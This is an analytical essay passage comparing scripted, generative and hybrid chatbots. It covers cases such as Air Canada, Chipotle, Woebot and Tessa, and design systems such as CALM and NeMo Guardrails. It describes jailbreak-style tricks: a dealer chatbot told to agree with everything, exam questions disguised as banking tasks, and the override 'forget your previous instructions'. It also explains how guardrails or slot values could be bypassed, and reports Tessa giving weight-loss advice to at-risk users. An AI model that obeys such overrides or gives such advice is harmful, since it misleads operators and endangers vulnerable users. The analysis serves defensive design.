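### From exam questions to customers

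Lei and colleagues argue that a chatbot has lost control when it answers a forbidden but harmless question, and they treat this as a proxy for the loss of its safety guardrails. Their experiment can't support that claim because it measures scope limits. Only the operator's instructions would make a model refuse an astronomy question, but the developer's refusal training also makes it more likely to refuse a dangerous request. A model can therefore have weak scope limits and strong conduct limits.

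The results also do not show how often real customers would lead a chatbot off topic. Few people would write a long role-play to get an exam answer from a bank's chatbot when a free general assistant would give it immediately. They would also get worse answers. When Lei and colleagues disguised exam questions as banking tasks, the accuracy of Llama-3.3 (70B) fell from 83.5% to 71.3%. But the test did not include revising a disguise after a refusal, so the models might do worse against a determined user than the results suggest.

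Some of the exam questions may have been on topic for some assistants. A small language model checked each question against only one assistant, chosen at random, before all 21 received it. A nutrition question that is irrelevant to a bank's assistant could be reasonable to ask a health assistant. This probably affects only a few questions, because most assistants had very narrow jobs.

### Company chatbots that write code

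In 2026, social media users claimed that they could get several large companies' customer-service chatbots to write computer code for free. The best-confirmed case is Amazon's. The trade publication CIO reproduced examples in which Amazon's customer-service chatbot wrote a short program and gave a recipe for spaghetti bolognese (*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, 2026). The trade site CX Foundation (2026) described similar behaviour in Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and reported in March that Amazon had not yet tightened its limits.

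The business magazine Fast Company reports more serious claims that Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals, and that in another instance it described ways for minors to buy alcohol. Those would be failures of conduct limits. The claims come from Reddit users and researchers, including some at Lasso Security, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject. Fast Company gives no sign of having repeated their tests.

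The evidence for the McDonald's story is much weaker. Posts claimed that the company's customer-service chatbot would debug Python code, and one suggested using it instead of a paid AI subscription. According to Fast Company, the posts on Instagram all used the same image as proof. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fraudulent. This doesn't settle whether the exploit worked, so the case isn't an established failure.

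The Chipotle case is harder to judge. In March 2026, a viral post appeared to show Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, writing code. Sally Evans, a Chipotle spokeswoman, told CIO that the post was photoshopped and that Pepper neither used generative AI nor could write code. She did not answer follow-up questions about what technology it used. An earlier TechTarget description mentions natural language processing, which could mean either a scripted chatbot with a classifier or a generative one.

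In June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* contradicted the denial, reporting that Pepper did write Python code, that developers connected it to a coding tool, and that Chipotle then changed its system to stop them. The article describes Pepper's underlying software, Amelia, as an automated conversation algorithm, which again leaves it unclear whether Amelia used a language model.

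The viral image could be fake even if Pepper could write code. If Gizmodo is right that Pepper could write new code on request, some part of the system was generative, because a scripted chatbot can only choose among prewritten replies. Until Chipotle explains what Pepper ran on, the case is poor evidence about either kind of chatbot.

McLaughlin and Holmes report in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that some suppliers struggle to keep generative customer-service chatbots on topic. Their example is Sierra, a start-up that apologised to the clothing company Gap.

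These stories show that off-topic answers happen outside the laboratory but, like the screenshots of Luda, they are no guide to how often.

### Promises that cost money

A chatbot that gives out a spaghetti recipe does its operator little harm, but one that makes a promise about money can do more. According to Fast Company, in late 2023 a user told the ChatGPT-powered sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with everything the user said, and it then agreed to sell a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar. This account is second-hand, and a chatbot's agreement to a sale is not the same as a binding contract.

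In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

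Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, and that reasonable reliance on it had led to a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of that website against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

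Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot, so the ruling does not establish whether it was scripted or generative. Other accounts are less careful and imply that it was generative. In the legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls it an "AI chatbot" and presents the decision as a step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Fast Company writes that the chatbot fabricated a discount procedure.

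There are some hints that a person wrote the chatbot's reply. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply contained a link and bold text. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. None of this proves that a person wrote the reply, since companies could already use language models in 2022. But an out-of-date or badly worded sentence in a script, like the one about the parcel company's depot hours, would produce the same failure.

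The Air Canada case does not fit Lei and colleagues' argument, though they cite it as an example of what may happen when a chatbot can't keep to its job. Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares, which was clearly in scope. A chatbot with a perfect score on OffTopicEval could have given the same answer, because the test measures whether a chatbot responds to in-scope questions, not whether its responses are true.

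A sincere customer may therefore cost the parcel company more than one who tries to trick its chatbot. A customer who asks about compensation, believes the reply and acts on it has a case much like Moffatt's, whereas one who has spent twenty messages coaxing the chatbot into promising £500 would find it difficult to show that he reasonably relied on the promise. A small-claims decision from one Canadian province does not bind courts elsewhere, but Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to scripted and generative chatbots, because he thought it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

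### The cost of off-topic answers

Operators usually pay for a language model by the token, or pay for the computers that run it, so every off-topic answer costs them money. In April 2026, *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* collected estimates from security specialists and analysts. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, estimated that an ordinary customer-service exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000. He warned that freeloaders making up 5% of a chatbot's traffic could seriously damage its budget.

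If off-topic conversations make up a share s of the total and each costs k times as much as an ordinary one, their share of the cost is

s·k / (s·k + 1 − s).

With Kale's figures, s = 0.05 and k = 10, off-topic conversations account for 0.5 / 1.45, or about 34%, of spending. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, an analyst firm, suggested that 5–8% of traffic could consume a quarter or more of spending. To reach a quarter, off-topic conversations would have to cost about 6.3 times as much as ordinary ones if they are 5% of traffic, or 3.8 times if they are 8%. The two estimates are compatible, but neither man gave a measurement of how much traffic is off topic, and Kale's 5% is an illustration.

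The tenfold difference may also be an overestimate. If Kale's figures leave out the system prompt, and that prompt is 2,000 tokens, an ordinary exchange uses about 2,250 tokens and a programming request about 4,000. Off-topic requests that made up 5% of traffic would then use only 8.6% of the tokens.

Programming requests may make up a large share of the bill and still cost little. Suppose the parcel company pays £10 per million tokens, an invented price, and handles a million conversations a month. Excluding the system prompt, 950,000 ordinary conversations of 250 tokens each would cost £2,375, and 50,000 programming requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost £1,000. A few disputes like Moffatt's could also cost £1,000.

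Others who spoke to CIO doubted the problem was serious. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said most large organisations had unlimited-use plans or ran their own models, and he did not expect the misuse to "break the bank". Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asked why anyone would use a shop's chatbot for programming when ChatGPT has a free version. Kale replied that free versions limit complex requests, while company chatbots often have no limit on use. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion piece published the next day, suggested that companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving their customers.

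That advice is sensible when the freeloaders are people typing into a chat window, who can make only so many requests, but it works less well against software. In the Chipotle case, as Gizmodo describes it, developers connected the chatbot to a coding tool, which could send requests for as long as anyone used it. If such a tool sent the parcel company's chatbot 100,000 programming requests a month, the answers would cost £2,000 at the same invented price, nearly as much as the answers to all the genuine customers. An attacker could also send requests just to run up the bill, which security specialists call a "denial of wallet" attack. A scripted chatbot can receive a flood of messages too, but it doesn't run a language model for each reply, so a request for a Python program costs no more to answer than a question about where a parcel is.

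## What happened when the same service ran as a script and as a generative chatbot?

Amazon's shopping assistant and Air Canada's chatbot differ in so many ways that we can learn little about the effect of scripting by comparing them. Better evidence comes from running the same service both as a script and as a generative chatbot. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a review of chatbots for depression and anxiety, that such comparisons are rare. The most useful ones concern mental health and exercise, where a bad reply can do more harm than one about a late parcel.

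### The Woebot trial

Woebot was a self-help chatbot that led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and revise unhelpful thoughts. For a trial in October 2023, its maker, Woebot Health, prepared two versions of the same programme, one rules-based and one that used OpenAI language models for parts of the conversation. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. A contractor, Lindus Health, recruited 160 American adults and randomly assigned 79 to the rules-based version and 81 to the generative one for two weeks. People who had recently planned or attempted suicide could not take part.

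Both versions asked users how they felt and why, and offered an exercise to match their mood. Users in a low mood worked on challenging a negative thought, and those in a good mood wrote down three things they were grateful for.

| Measure | Rules-based | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction score | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Bond after two weeks | 3.9 | 3.9 |
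| Days active | 9 | 10 |
| Sessions | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 342.1 | 266.6 |
| Problems reflected accurately | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 66% | 62% |

Satisfaction and bond were about the same for both versions, but the trial was too small to rule out modest differences. The engagement figures are ambiguous. Campellone and colleagues suggest that the generative version may have been more efficient because it understood people in fewer exchanges, but its users may also have been less interested in talking to it.

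The large difference is in how well the chatbot reflected users' problems. Each version summarised the problem and asked whether it had understood, and the researchers counted how often the user agreed. When one user reported a stressful day and feeling depressed, the generative version said that the stress seemed to have left the user feeling down, and the user replied "pretty much". A language model can get this kind of agreement by rewording what the user typed, so the generative version's 98% doesn't measure deep understanding. Still, the rules-based version got nearly a third of problems wrong, which would annoy many people who had just described something painful.

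Participants were not told which version they had. In the generative group, 66% guessed correctly, compared with 34% in the rules-based group. If they had to choose between the two, about two-thirds of each group guessed that they had the generative version, so their guesses were no better than chance. Users who can't tell a script from a language model may try the same tricks on both.

### How the generative version handled a message

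Woebot Health put several checks between the user and the model. A typed message went through them in this order:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user clearly intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it found any, the software kept the message from the language model and offered a list of helplines. The rules-based version had the same classifier.
2. Another classifier judged whether the message was on topic. A misspelt answer or a request for an example counted as on topic. An unrelated question or a string of random letters did not, and the chatbot steered the user back to the exercise.
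3. If the message passed, the software sent it to the model with a short set of rules. The model was not to diagnose, give medical advice, answer off-topic questions or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's words. If it could not answer, it had to apologise and repeat its request.
4. Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the model, ran its own filter on both the incoming text and the reply. The filter looked for harmful content such as hate, sexual violence and self-harm.
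5. Woebot Health's software checked that the reply was in the required format and contained no word from a banned list. Only then did the user see it.

The on-topic classifier treated commands such as "forget your previous instructions" as off-topic. If it flagged a command, the model never received it, and the user learned no more than they would have from a scripted fallback. But the exercises asked people to describe their thoughts in their own words, so someone could hide a command in an apparently sincere description. Campellone and colleagues give no error rate for the classifier.

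They stress that no participant could interact directly with the model. The model also seems to have written only a small part of the conversation. The 81 users in the generative group averaged 266.6 exchanges each, or about 21,600 in total, but the model produced only 2,207 replies. If an exchange means one message and one reply, about nine in ten of the chatbot's replies were prewritten. The trial therefore compared a script with a hybrid chatbot, and its results provide little evidence about a language model that writes everything.

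### Zero failures in 2,207 replies

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users, each with a life situation, a mood and three negative thoughts, and saw no broken rules. After the trial, two members of the study team checked all 2,207 replies the model had generated, and the lead investigator settled disagreements. They found none that gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

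The team marked four replies as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, all sent to one user in a single session after the user had typed a message in Spanish. The fourth was to someone who had said only that they were hungover. The chatbot replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Most therapists would probably worry more about that reply than about the Spanish ones, but it passed because none of the rules covered it. Campellone and colleagues first say the Spanish replies broke no guardrail, but later call them a "guardrail break".

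As with the parcel company's test conversations, a clean record only puts a limit on the failure rate. If the replies were independent, the 95% upper limit would be the rate p at which (1 − p)²²⁰⁷ equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2207) ≈ 0.00136, or about 0.14%.

The true rate could therefore be as high as one reply in about 740.

The replies were not independent, however. Each user received about 27 of them on average, and a user who writes in an unusual way can cause several bad replies in a row, as the Spanish speaker did. A more cautious calculation counts people instead. If all 81 participants received generated replies and none saw a failure, the upper limit on the share of such users who would see at least one in two weeks is

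1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%.

For a service with 100,000 users, that limit would allow up to 3,600 people to see a failure.

Both limits apply only to people who use the chatbot as the participants did. The researchers recruited people willing to try a mental-health app and did not ask anyone to attack it. The concern classifier also removed some of the most dangerous messages before the model could mishandle them. It flagged at least one message from 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the rules-based group.

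All the authors list Woebot Health as their employer, so the study team that graded the replies was checking its own company's product. Lindus Health controlled recruitment and random assignment, which protects the comparison between the groups but not the grading. The team did not review the rules-based replies in the same way, so the trial provides no safety comparison between the two versions.

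The main model, text-davinci-003, is obsolete, and a newer model in the same pipeline could do better or worse. The public probably never had a chance to test this pipeline. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) report in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* that Woebot Health discontinued its app in 2025 and that the commercial version seems to have stayed scripted.

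Layers of checks around a limited use of the model kept its replies within four rules for two weeks, with users who mostly wanted help. The trial doesn't show how well those checks would hold up against people trying to break them. Measuring that would take paid attackers, like those Guo and colleagues used against GPT-5-Mini.

### Tessa as a script

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, was scripted at first and later became partly generative. Psychologists wrote its programme, Body Positive, for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The programme had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and healthy eating. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, provided the software.

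Researchers have rarely studied the safety of scripted mental-health chatbots. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review published in May 2026, explains that prewritten content left little room for unpredictable harmful replies. However, in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) examined up to 52,129 messages that 2,409 users sent to one such chatbot, Tessa, between September 2019 and May 2020, along with its replies.

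Tessa's worst replies were harmless sentences used in the wrong context. It asked users when they had felt best about their bodies, and one said it was when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa called it "awesome" that she could recognise a moment of confidence. It asked another user for a small healthy eating goal, and when she replied "Don't eat", it told her to pat herself on the back. The psychologists had written both lines for users who gave the expected answers.

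X2AI's own modules caused other errors. One user, who was not probing the chatbot, promised herself to move on from negative conversations about her body because she was only hurting herself with them. Her words "hurting myself" triggered a crisis module, which asked whether she had thought about taking her life. She said no, but the conversation kept repeating itself until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left.

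The team could repair these faults once it found them. It replaced the praise with neutral sentences, added replies for negative answers and switched off most of the keyword modules, but kept the crisis module for real emergencies. Reviewing the transcripts took no more than 60 hours over six months. The team found only minor errors in the 26,305 lines of user messages it reviewed after 10 March 2020. It did not test whether users were better off. Some repairs were also incomplete. For example, the revised reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question but still did not address what she had said.

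Tessa was a scripted chatbot, because its AI only helped to choose among prewritten replies. Chan and colleagues call it a hybrid because X2AI's software used AI to judge whether an answer was positive, negative or unsure. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, go further and argue that its inappropriate replies show it was not truly rule-based. Their example is a user who listed everything she hated about herself and was told to keep recognising her great qualities. But a script with one fixed reply for every answer fails in the same way, and Chan and colleagues' remedy included judging the tone of answers.

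### Tessa after the upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. In May 2023 it was about to close its telephone helpline and was promoting Tessa as a prevention resource. A NEDA spokeswoman, Sarah Chase, had told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script".

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tested Tessa by asking how it supported people with eating disorders. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023) reports that Tessa's suggestions included "healthy eating habits", and that when she asked for details, it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. Gizmodo reports that she had already told it about her eating disorder. Chase publicly called Maxwell's account a lie, then apologised and deleted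 her comments after seeing screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

The advice was dangerous because NEDA's chatbot was for people with or at risk of eating disorders. A general filter for harmful content might well have let it through, because slimming clubs give the same advice to people without an eating disorder.

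NEDA and Cass disagreed about who had approved the change. Michiel Rauws, the chief executive of Cass, said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she said the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She also quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had delivered such content. That remark seems to conflict with his later account that the contract covered a generative feature. Neither quoted the contract in these reports, so an outsider can't tell who was right.

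They also disagreed about which harmful lines were scripted. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones such as chips. Rauws said this text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that created Tessa, said her team had not written it and it was not part of the original programme. Both accounts could be true, because Cass had its own modules and someone there might have written the line. If Rauws is right, a script gave dieting advice months before Maxwell's conversation. Ostroff thought the distinction made no difference to the person reading the advice.

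Rauws said that another bad reply, from early 2023, did come from the generative feature and that NEDA had reported it to Cass. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If his account is correct, someone at NEDA had seen the feature go wrong before the scandal.

### Was Tessa attacked?

Thompson also blamed an attack, telling VentureBeat (*Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*, 2023) that traffic had risen by 600% the week before and that "bad actors" had tried to trick Tessa. Even so, she said, only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were off-message. In HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), Rauws distinguished between people who had tested Tessa out of concern and others who had tried to trick it. Neither he nor Thompson gave numbers for the two groups. The extra traffic came at about the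 time NPR reported that the helpline was closing, so curiosity may explain some of it.

Maxwell was testing how Tessa would respond, but she used no tricks. She began with a question that Tessa was meant to handle and then asked for more detail, so an attack does not explain her conversation. Other people's tricks could have affected the replies she received only if Tessa carried something over from one conversation to the next, as Microsoft's Tay did, and neither NEDA nor Cass said that it had.

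If Thompson's percentage is right, about 25 messages were off-message. That rate is within the limit from the Woebot trial, so Woebot's perfect score could not rule out a failure rate like the one that got Tessa withdrawn. If 0.1% of Woebot's generated replies had broken a rule, the chance of finding none in 2,207 would have been 0.999²²⁰⁷, or about 11%, assuming independence. The comparison doesn't mean that Woebot was as unsafe as Tessa, because the two services counted different things and nobody outside NEDA and Cass has checked Thompson's figure.

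Tessa's history also can't show how much more often the generative version failed. Its traffic and users changed along with the software, and the researchers who had read transcripts every month during development were not described as still doing so when Maxwell tried it. Even failures that look scripted are hard to attribute by then. When Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, tried Tessa that spring with questions callers often asked, it gave her completely unrelated links, according to KFF Health News. Either a script that misread her questions or the generative feature could have caused this.

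The case shows that what an operator knows about a scripted chatbot can become outdated without warning. Chase's claim that Tessa could not go off script was true of the programme the researchers had tested, but not of the chatbot on NEDA's website. Sharp and colleagues similarly conclude that trial results for a scripted chatbot do not apply to a generative one, and that results for a generative chatbot may no longer hold after an upgrade.

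### Four therapy chatbots compared

Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2025), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, compared a script with a freely generating model more directly. Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote more than 1,800 lines of dialogue on 26 topics to encourage physical activity. The dialogues used cognitive behavioural therapy and motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers then built four chatbots:

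- **Rule-based:** it followed the dialogues exactly.
- **Plain model:** GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, received the topic and its definition but not the dialogues.
- **Fine-tuned model:** GPT-4o after further training on the dialogues.
- **Prompted model:** GPT-4o received, at each turn, the conversation so far and the next steps that the dialogues allowed.

In the first study, 43 people tried all four chatbots in varying order during a half-hour online session and rated each from 1 to 5. The researchers also counted how many of the experts' questions each chatbot asked and how many topics it brought to a natural end.

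| Chatbot | Experts' questions asked (%) | Topics finished (%) | Empathy | Following motivational interviewing | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.81 | 100.00 | 2.53 | 3.13 | 3.60 |
| Plain model | 12.62 | 85.71 | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.56 |
| Fine-tuned model | 70.24 | 71.43 | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.61 |
| Prompted model | 96.42 | 97.62 | 3.07 | 3.74 | 3.82 |

All three generative versions seemed more empathetic than the script, though the best scored only just above the midpoint of the scale. The prompted model also did significantly better than the script on language, engagement, motivation to change and adherence to motivational interviewing. Usability did not differ significantly. Sun and colleagues made 24 comparisons with the rule-based chatbot, and about one would be expected to look significant by chance alone. Seven were significant, five of them for the prompted model,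 so its overall advantage is more convincing than any single result.

Users' comments help explain the ratings. One liked the rule-based chatbot because it was "really straightforward and clear". Another complained, "There was no flexibility in what I could talk about", and a third found it more like a good lesson than a conversation. One user of the plain model said its examples were not clear and that "sometimes I don't know what I should say". Another praised the prompted model for answering specific questions and then returning to the earlier subject. Users apparently valued being led through the material, as long as they could interrupt.

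A follow-up study with 21 people over ten days tested a looser arrangement. At each turn, one model chose between a question, a reflection on what the user had said, and advice. A second model then reworded an expert's question or advice, or wrote a reflection without a script. Sun and colleagues report that this version matched the fully scripted prompting while needing less than 40% of the expert-written content. But a study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference in effectiveness.

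The first study came a little closer than the Woebot trial to testing the chatbots' limits, because participants could ask the fine-tuned and prompted models questions outside the script to see whether they would return to it. But the participants were volunteers in a study about exercise, and the published measures don't include how often they asked such questions or what the chatbots answered. Asking 96.42% of the experts' questions is evidence that the chatbot was steered successfully, but not that it was confined, since it could ask every question on the list and still give dangerous advice in between.

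## How can a script stay in charge while a language model handles the language?

A hybrid chatbot can use a language model to understand customers without letting the model say whatever it likes. How much control the operator keeps depends on which decisions it gives to the model. Suppose a parcel customer writes, "The box was a bit dented, so you owe me £500." The designers could give the model any of these jobs, listed from the least freedom to the most:

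- The model only interprets the message. It turns the text into something ordinary code can use, such as "damage claim, £500". A flow, meaning a sequence of steps written in advance, then asks for a photograph and sends an approved sentence saying that staff will review the claim. A probing customer may reach the wrong branch or get a wrong amount recorded, but he reads only approved text.
- The model picks an approved reply. One of the 120 replies is "Your refund is on its way", written for claims that staff have accepted. If the customer persuades the model to pick it now, he gets an approved sentence that is false in his case.
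- The model rewords approved content. The designers' sentence is "We can refund up to £20 for a damaged box." A customer who asks for a shorter version may be told "Yes, we can refund you", which nobody approved.
- The model writes freely inside one step of a fixed flow. At a step such as "answer questions about the claim", it composes the answer, and then the flow continues. During that step the customer may get a poem, an insult or a promise of £500.

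In all four designs, payments can stay in code that the model cannot alter. But a customer who relies on a chatbot's false promise may have a case like Jake Moffatt's even if the code blocks the payment, so the operator has to control the model's wording too.

### Interpretation only

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes CALM, a system from the chatbot company Rasa. CALM's language model usually turns a user's message into one to three commands, which the user never sees. The commands can start or cancel a flow, fill a slot, ask which flow the user meant, hand the conversation to a person, or call up small talk or an answer from a knowledge base. For "I want to transfer $55 to John", the model starts the transfer flow and fills in the recipient and the amount. Software checks the commands, then runs the flow until it needs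 another answer from the user.

The model reads the whole conversation, so it can interpret replies that most classifiers would get wrong. When the chatbot asks a traveller whether he is flying economy and he answers "sadly", the model records a yes.

Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a malicious user cannot override the business logic, because no command can remove or rewrite a flow. They argue this from the design and did not test it with attackers. The argument is convincing for the order of the steps, but not for the values in the slots. If the parcel chatbot had a "photo checked" slot and a customer got the model to fill it, the customer would skip the check without changing the flow. Designers therefore have to let only code fill such slots. In Bocklisch and colleagues' own transfer flow, nothing can fill the final confirmation slot until the chatbot has asked for confirmation.

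CALM, too, can send text that no one has approved. It can let a language model write answers from search results, and an optional component rewords templates to suit the conversation. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the reworded text may not keep the exact meaning. Even without these features, the confirmation question repeats whatever the user gave as the recipient, so it carries the usual risk of templates that copy free text.

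To evaluate CALM, its developers, who all worked at Rasa, built a banking assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with Rasa's older intent classifier. The CALM version passed 68 of 71 test conversations, compared with 34 for the older version, and needed 1,169 lines of code and data instead of 1,713. However, the developers had used the same 71 conversations as a guide while building both versions, and the tests varied what users did more than how they phrased it. *ADL* (2025), a paper about another language for building chatbots, also describes CALM as strictly following predefined logic, but this is a description of CALM's design rather than the result of a test under attack.

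### A rule model for public services

A Danish project applies the same division of labour to government services, where the outcome has to follow the law. Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, write the rules as a Dynamic Condition Response graph. Each box in the graph is an activity, such as answering a question or setting a deadline. An arrow between two activities means that the first must come before the second, makes it obligatory, adds it to the process or removes it. For instance, once a case manager asks a student for more medical information, setting a deadline becomes obligatory. If the deadline passes without a reply, the student can no longer send the information.

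A program called the rule engine keeps track of which activities are enabled (allowed now) and which are pending (still required). The prototype chatbot advises people who have been in close contact with someone infected with Covid-19, and works as follows:

1. The engine finds a question that is both pending and enabled, and the chatbot asks it. If no pending question is enabled yet, the chatbot asks another enabled one, which may unlock it.
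2. The citizen chooses an option, types an answer or corrects an earlier one.
3. If the citizen typed an answer, the language model receives it with the current question, the other open questions and the types of answer they accept. It returns a value for the current question and any values it can infer for the others. Asked whether he lived with the infected person, one user typed "No way, it is my neighbor", and the model returned "No".
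4. Software checks that the value has the right type, such as a date or one of the listed options. If it does not, the chatbot asks again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. The engine records the answer and works out again which questions are enabled, pending or excluded.
6. Before it asks a new question, the chatbot shows the citizen each inferred value, which counts only if he confirms it.
7. When nothing is pending, the engine gives its conclusion.

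A citizen's claim to be exempt from the rules has no effect unless one of the questions accepts that as an answer. The remaining danger is that the model returns a wrong value of the right type. If it reads "not any more" as "yes", the engine will apply the rules correctly to a false fact. The model gives no confidence score, so the software cannot ask the citizen to confirm only the doubtful readings, as the speech systems with three thresholds do.

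Chalkidis and colleagues rely on the citizen to notice mistakes. The chatbot displays its interpretation under each answer, with a pencil icon for changing it. Oddly, the citizen must explicitly confirm inferred values but not the answer to the current question. A citizen in a hurry could miss a misreading, and a dishonest one would leave it alone if it helped him, or could simply lie in his answers.

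The design has not yet been evaluated. Chalkidis and colleagues plan to test it on invented cases reviewed by case workers, assessing legal correctness, interpretation, clarity and efficiency. Their plan does not mention hostile users. One of the researchers works for DCR Solutions, which supplies the rule engine.

### Colang, a language for flows

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, lets designers give the model any of the four jobs, sometimes by changing only a few words. They write the flows in a language called Colang. Colang matches messages to flows through canonical forms, which NVIDIA defines as simplified paraphrases of what somebody said. "I'd like my money back" might become "user asked for refund". To produce one, the toolkit finds the most similar example messages and shows them to the model. An invented flow for the parcel chatbot could look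 like this:

```
import core
import llm

flow user asked for refund
  user said "I want a refund" or user said "give me my money back"

flow bot explain refunds
  bot say "Staff decide every refund. Please fill in the claim form."

flow handling refunds
  user asked for refund
  bot explain refunds

flow main
  activate llm continuation
  activate handling refunds
```

The first flow gives two examples of a refund request, the second contains the approved reply, and the third connects the request to the reply. "Bot say" sends the exact words in quotation marks. If the designer writes "bot say something like" instead, the model rewords them. In an example from NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, part of the toolkit's documentation, "How are you" becomes "Hi there, how are you today?" Where a flow contains three dots, the model writes that part itself. NVIDIA uses this method to build an example assistant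 that talks about cars.

### When a message matches no flow

Unlike the intents of a scripted chatbot, the canonical forms are an open list. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, explain that the model can invent a new one for an unexpected message. If the form matches a flow, the flow determines the next step; otherwise, the model can decide the next step as well as the wording. In their example, the designers of a travel chatbot have written a flow for booking bus tickets, and the model should make up a similar one for a customer who wants a flight. An operator that sells only bus tickets would not want the model to do this.

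In the parcel example, the line "activate llm continuation" gives the model this freedom. NVIDIA's documentation shows the effect with a chatbot whose only written flow answers greetings. The chatbot can still explain the difference between lemons and limes when a user asks. Another example chatbot has a flow for refusing insults and political questions. This chatbot refuses to say which party to vote for, although the designer's only example of a political question was about the best president. It then tells a joke on request, because no flow covers jokes.

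With continuation on, the chatbot is generative except where a flow applies. The parcel customer would get the fixed sentence about refunds, but if he asked for a mocking poem, he would get whatever the model generated. He might also avoid the refund flow by wording his demand so that the model assigns it another canonical form, such as "user asked for a story".

Continuation can also hide a designer's mistakes. One continuation setting makes the model write any flow that the code uses but does not define. If the designer misspelt "bot explain refunds" in the third flow, the model could write its own explanation of refunds, and the chatbot would appear to work.

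The designers can turn on the matching without the continuation. In NVIDIA's example of this, the chatbot does not reply to "what can you do for me", so the designers have to add a flow that catches unmatched messages and sends a fallback.

Rebedea and colleagues tested the matching on 231 ordinary banking messages covering 77 intents and found that each canonical form needed at least three examples for good results. They used hostile prompts only to test separate moderation checks. They advise against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety. The models they used date from 2023 or earlier.

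### From a flow diagram to code

*CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the Colang code. A designer describes the conversation flow as a diagram, with boxes for requesting information, calling an outside function or informing the user, and GPT-4o translates the diagram into a program. At every turn, the program checks for something simple such as a greeting, has a model fill all the slots from the conversation so far, and follows nested if-then rules to the next action. If the rules produce no action, the model picks one from the list of available actions, which includes fallbacks.

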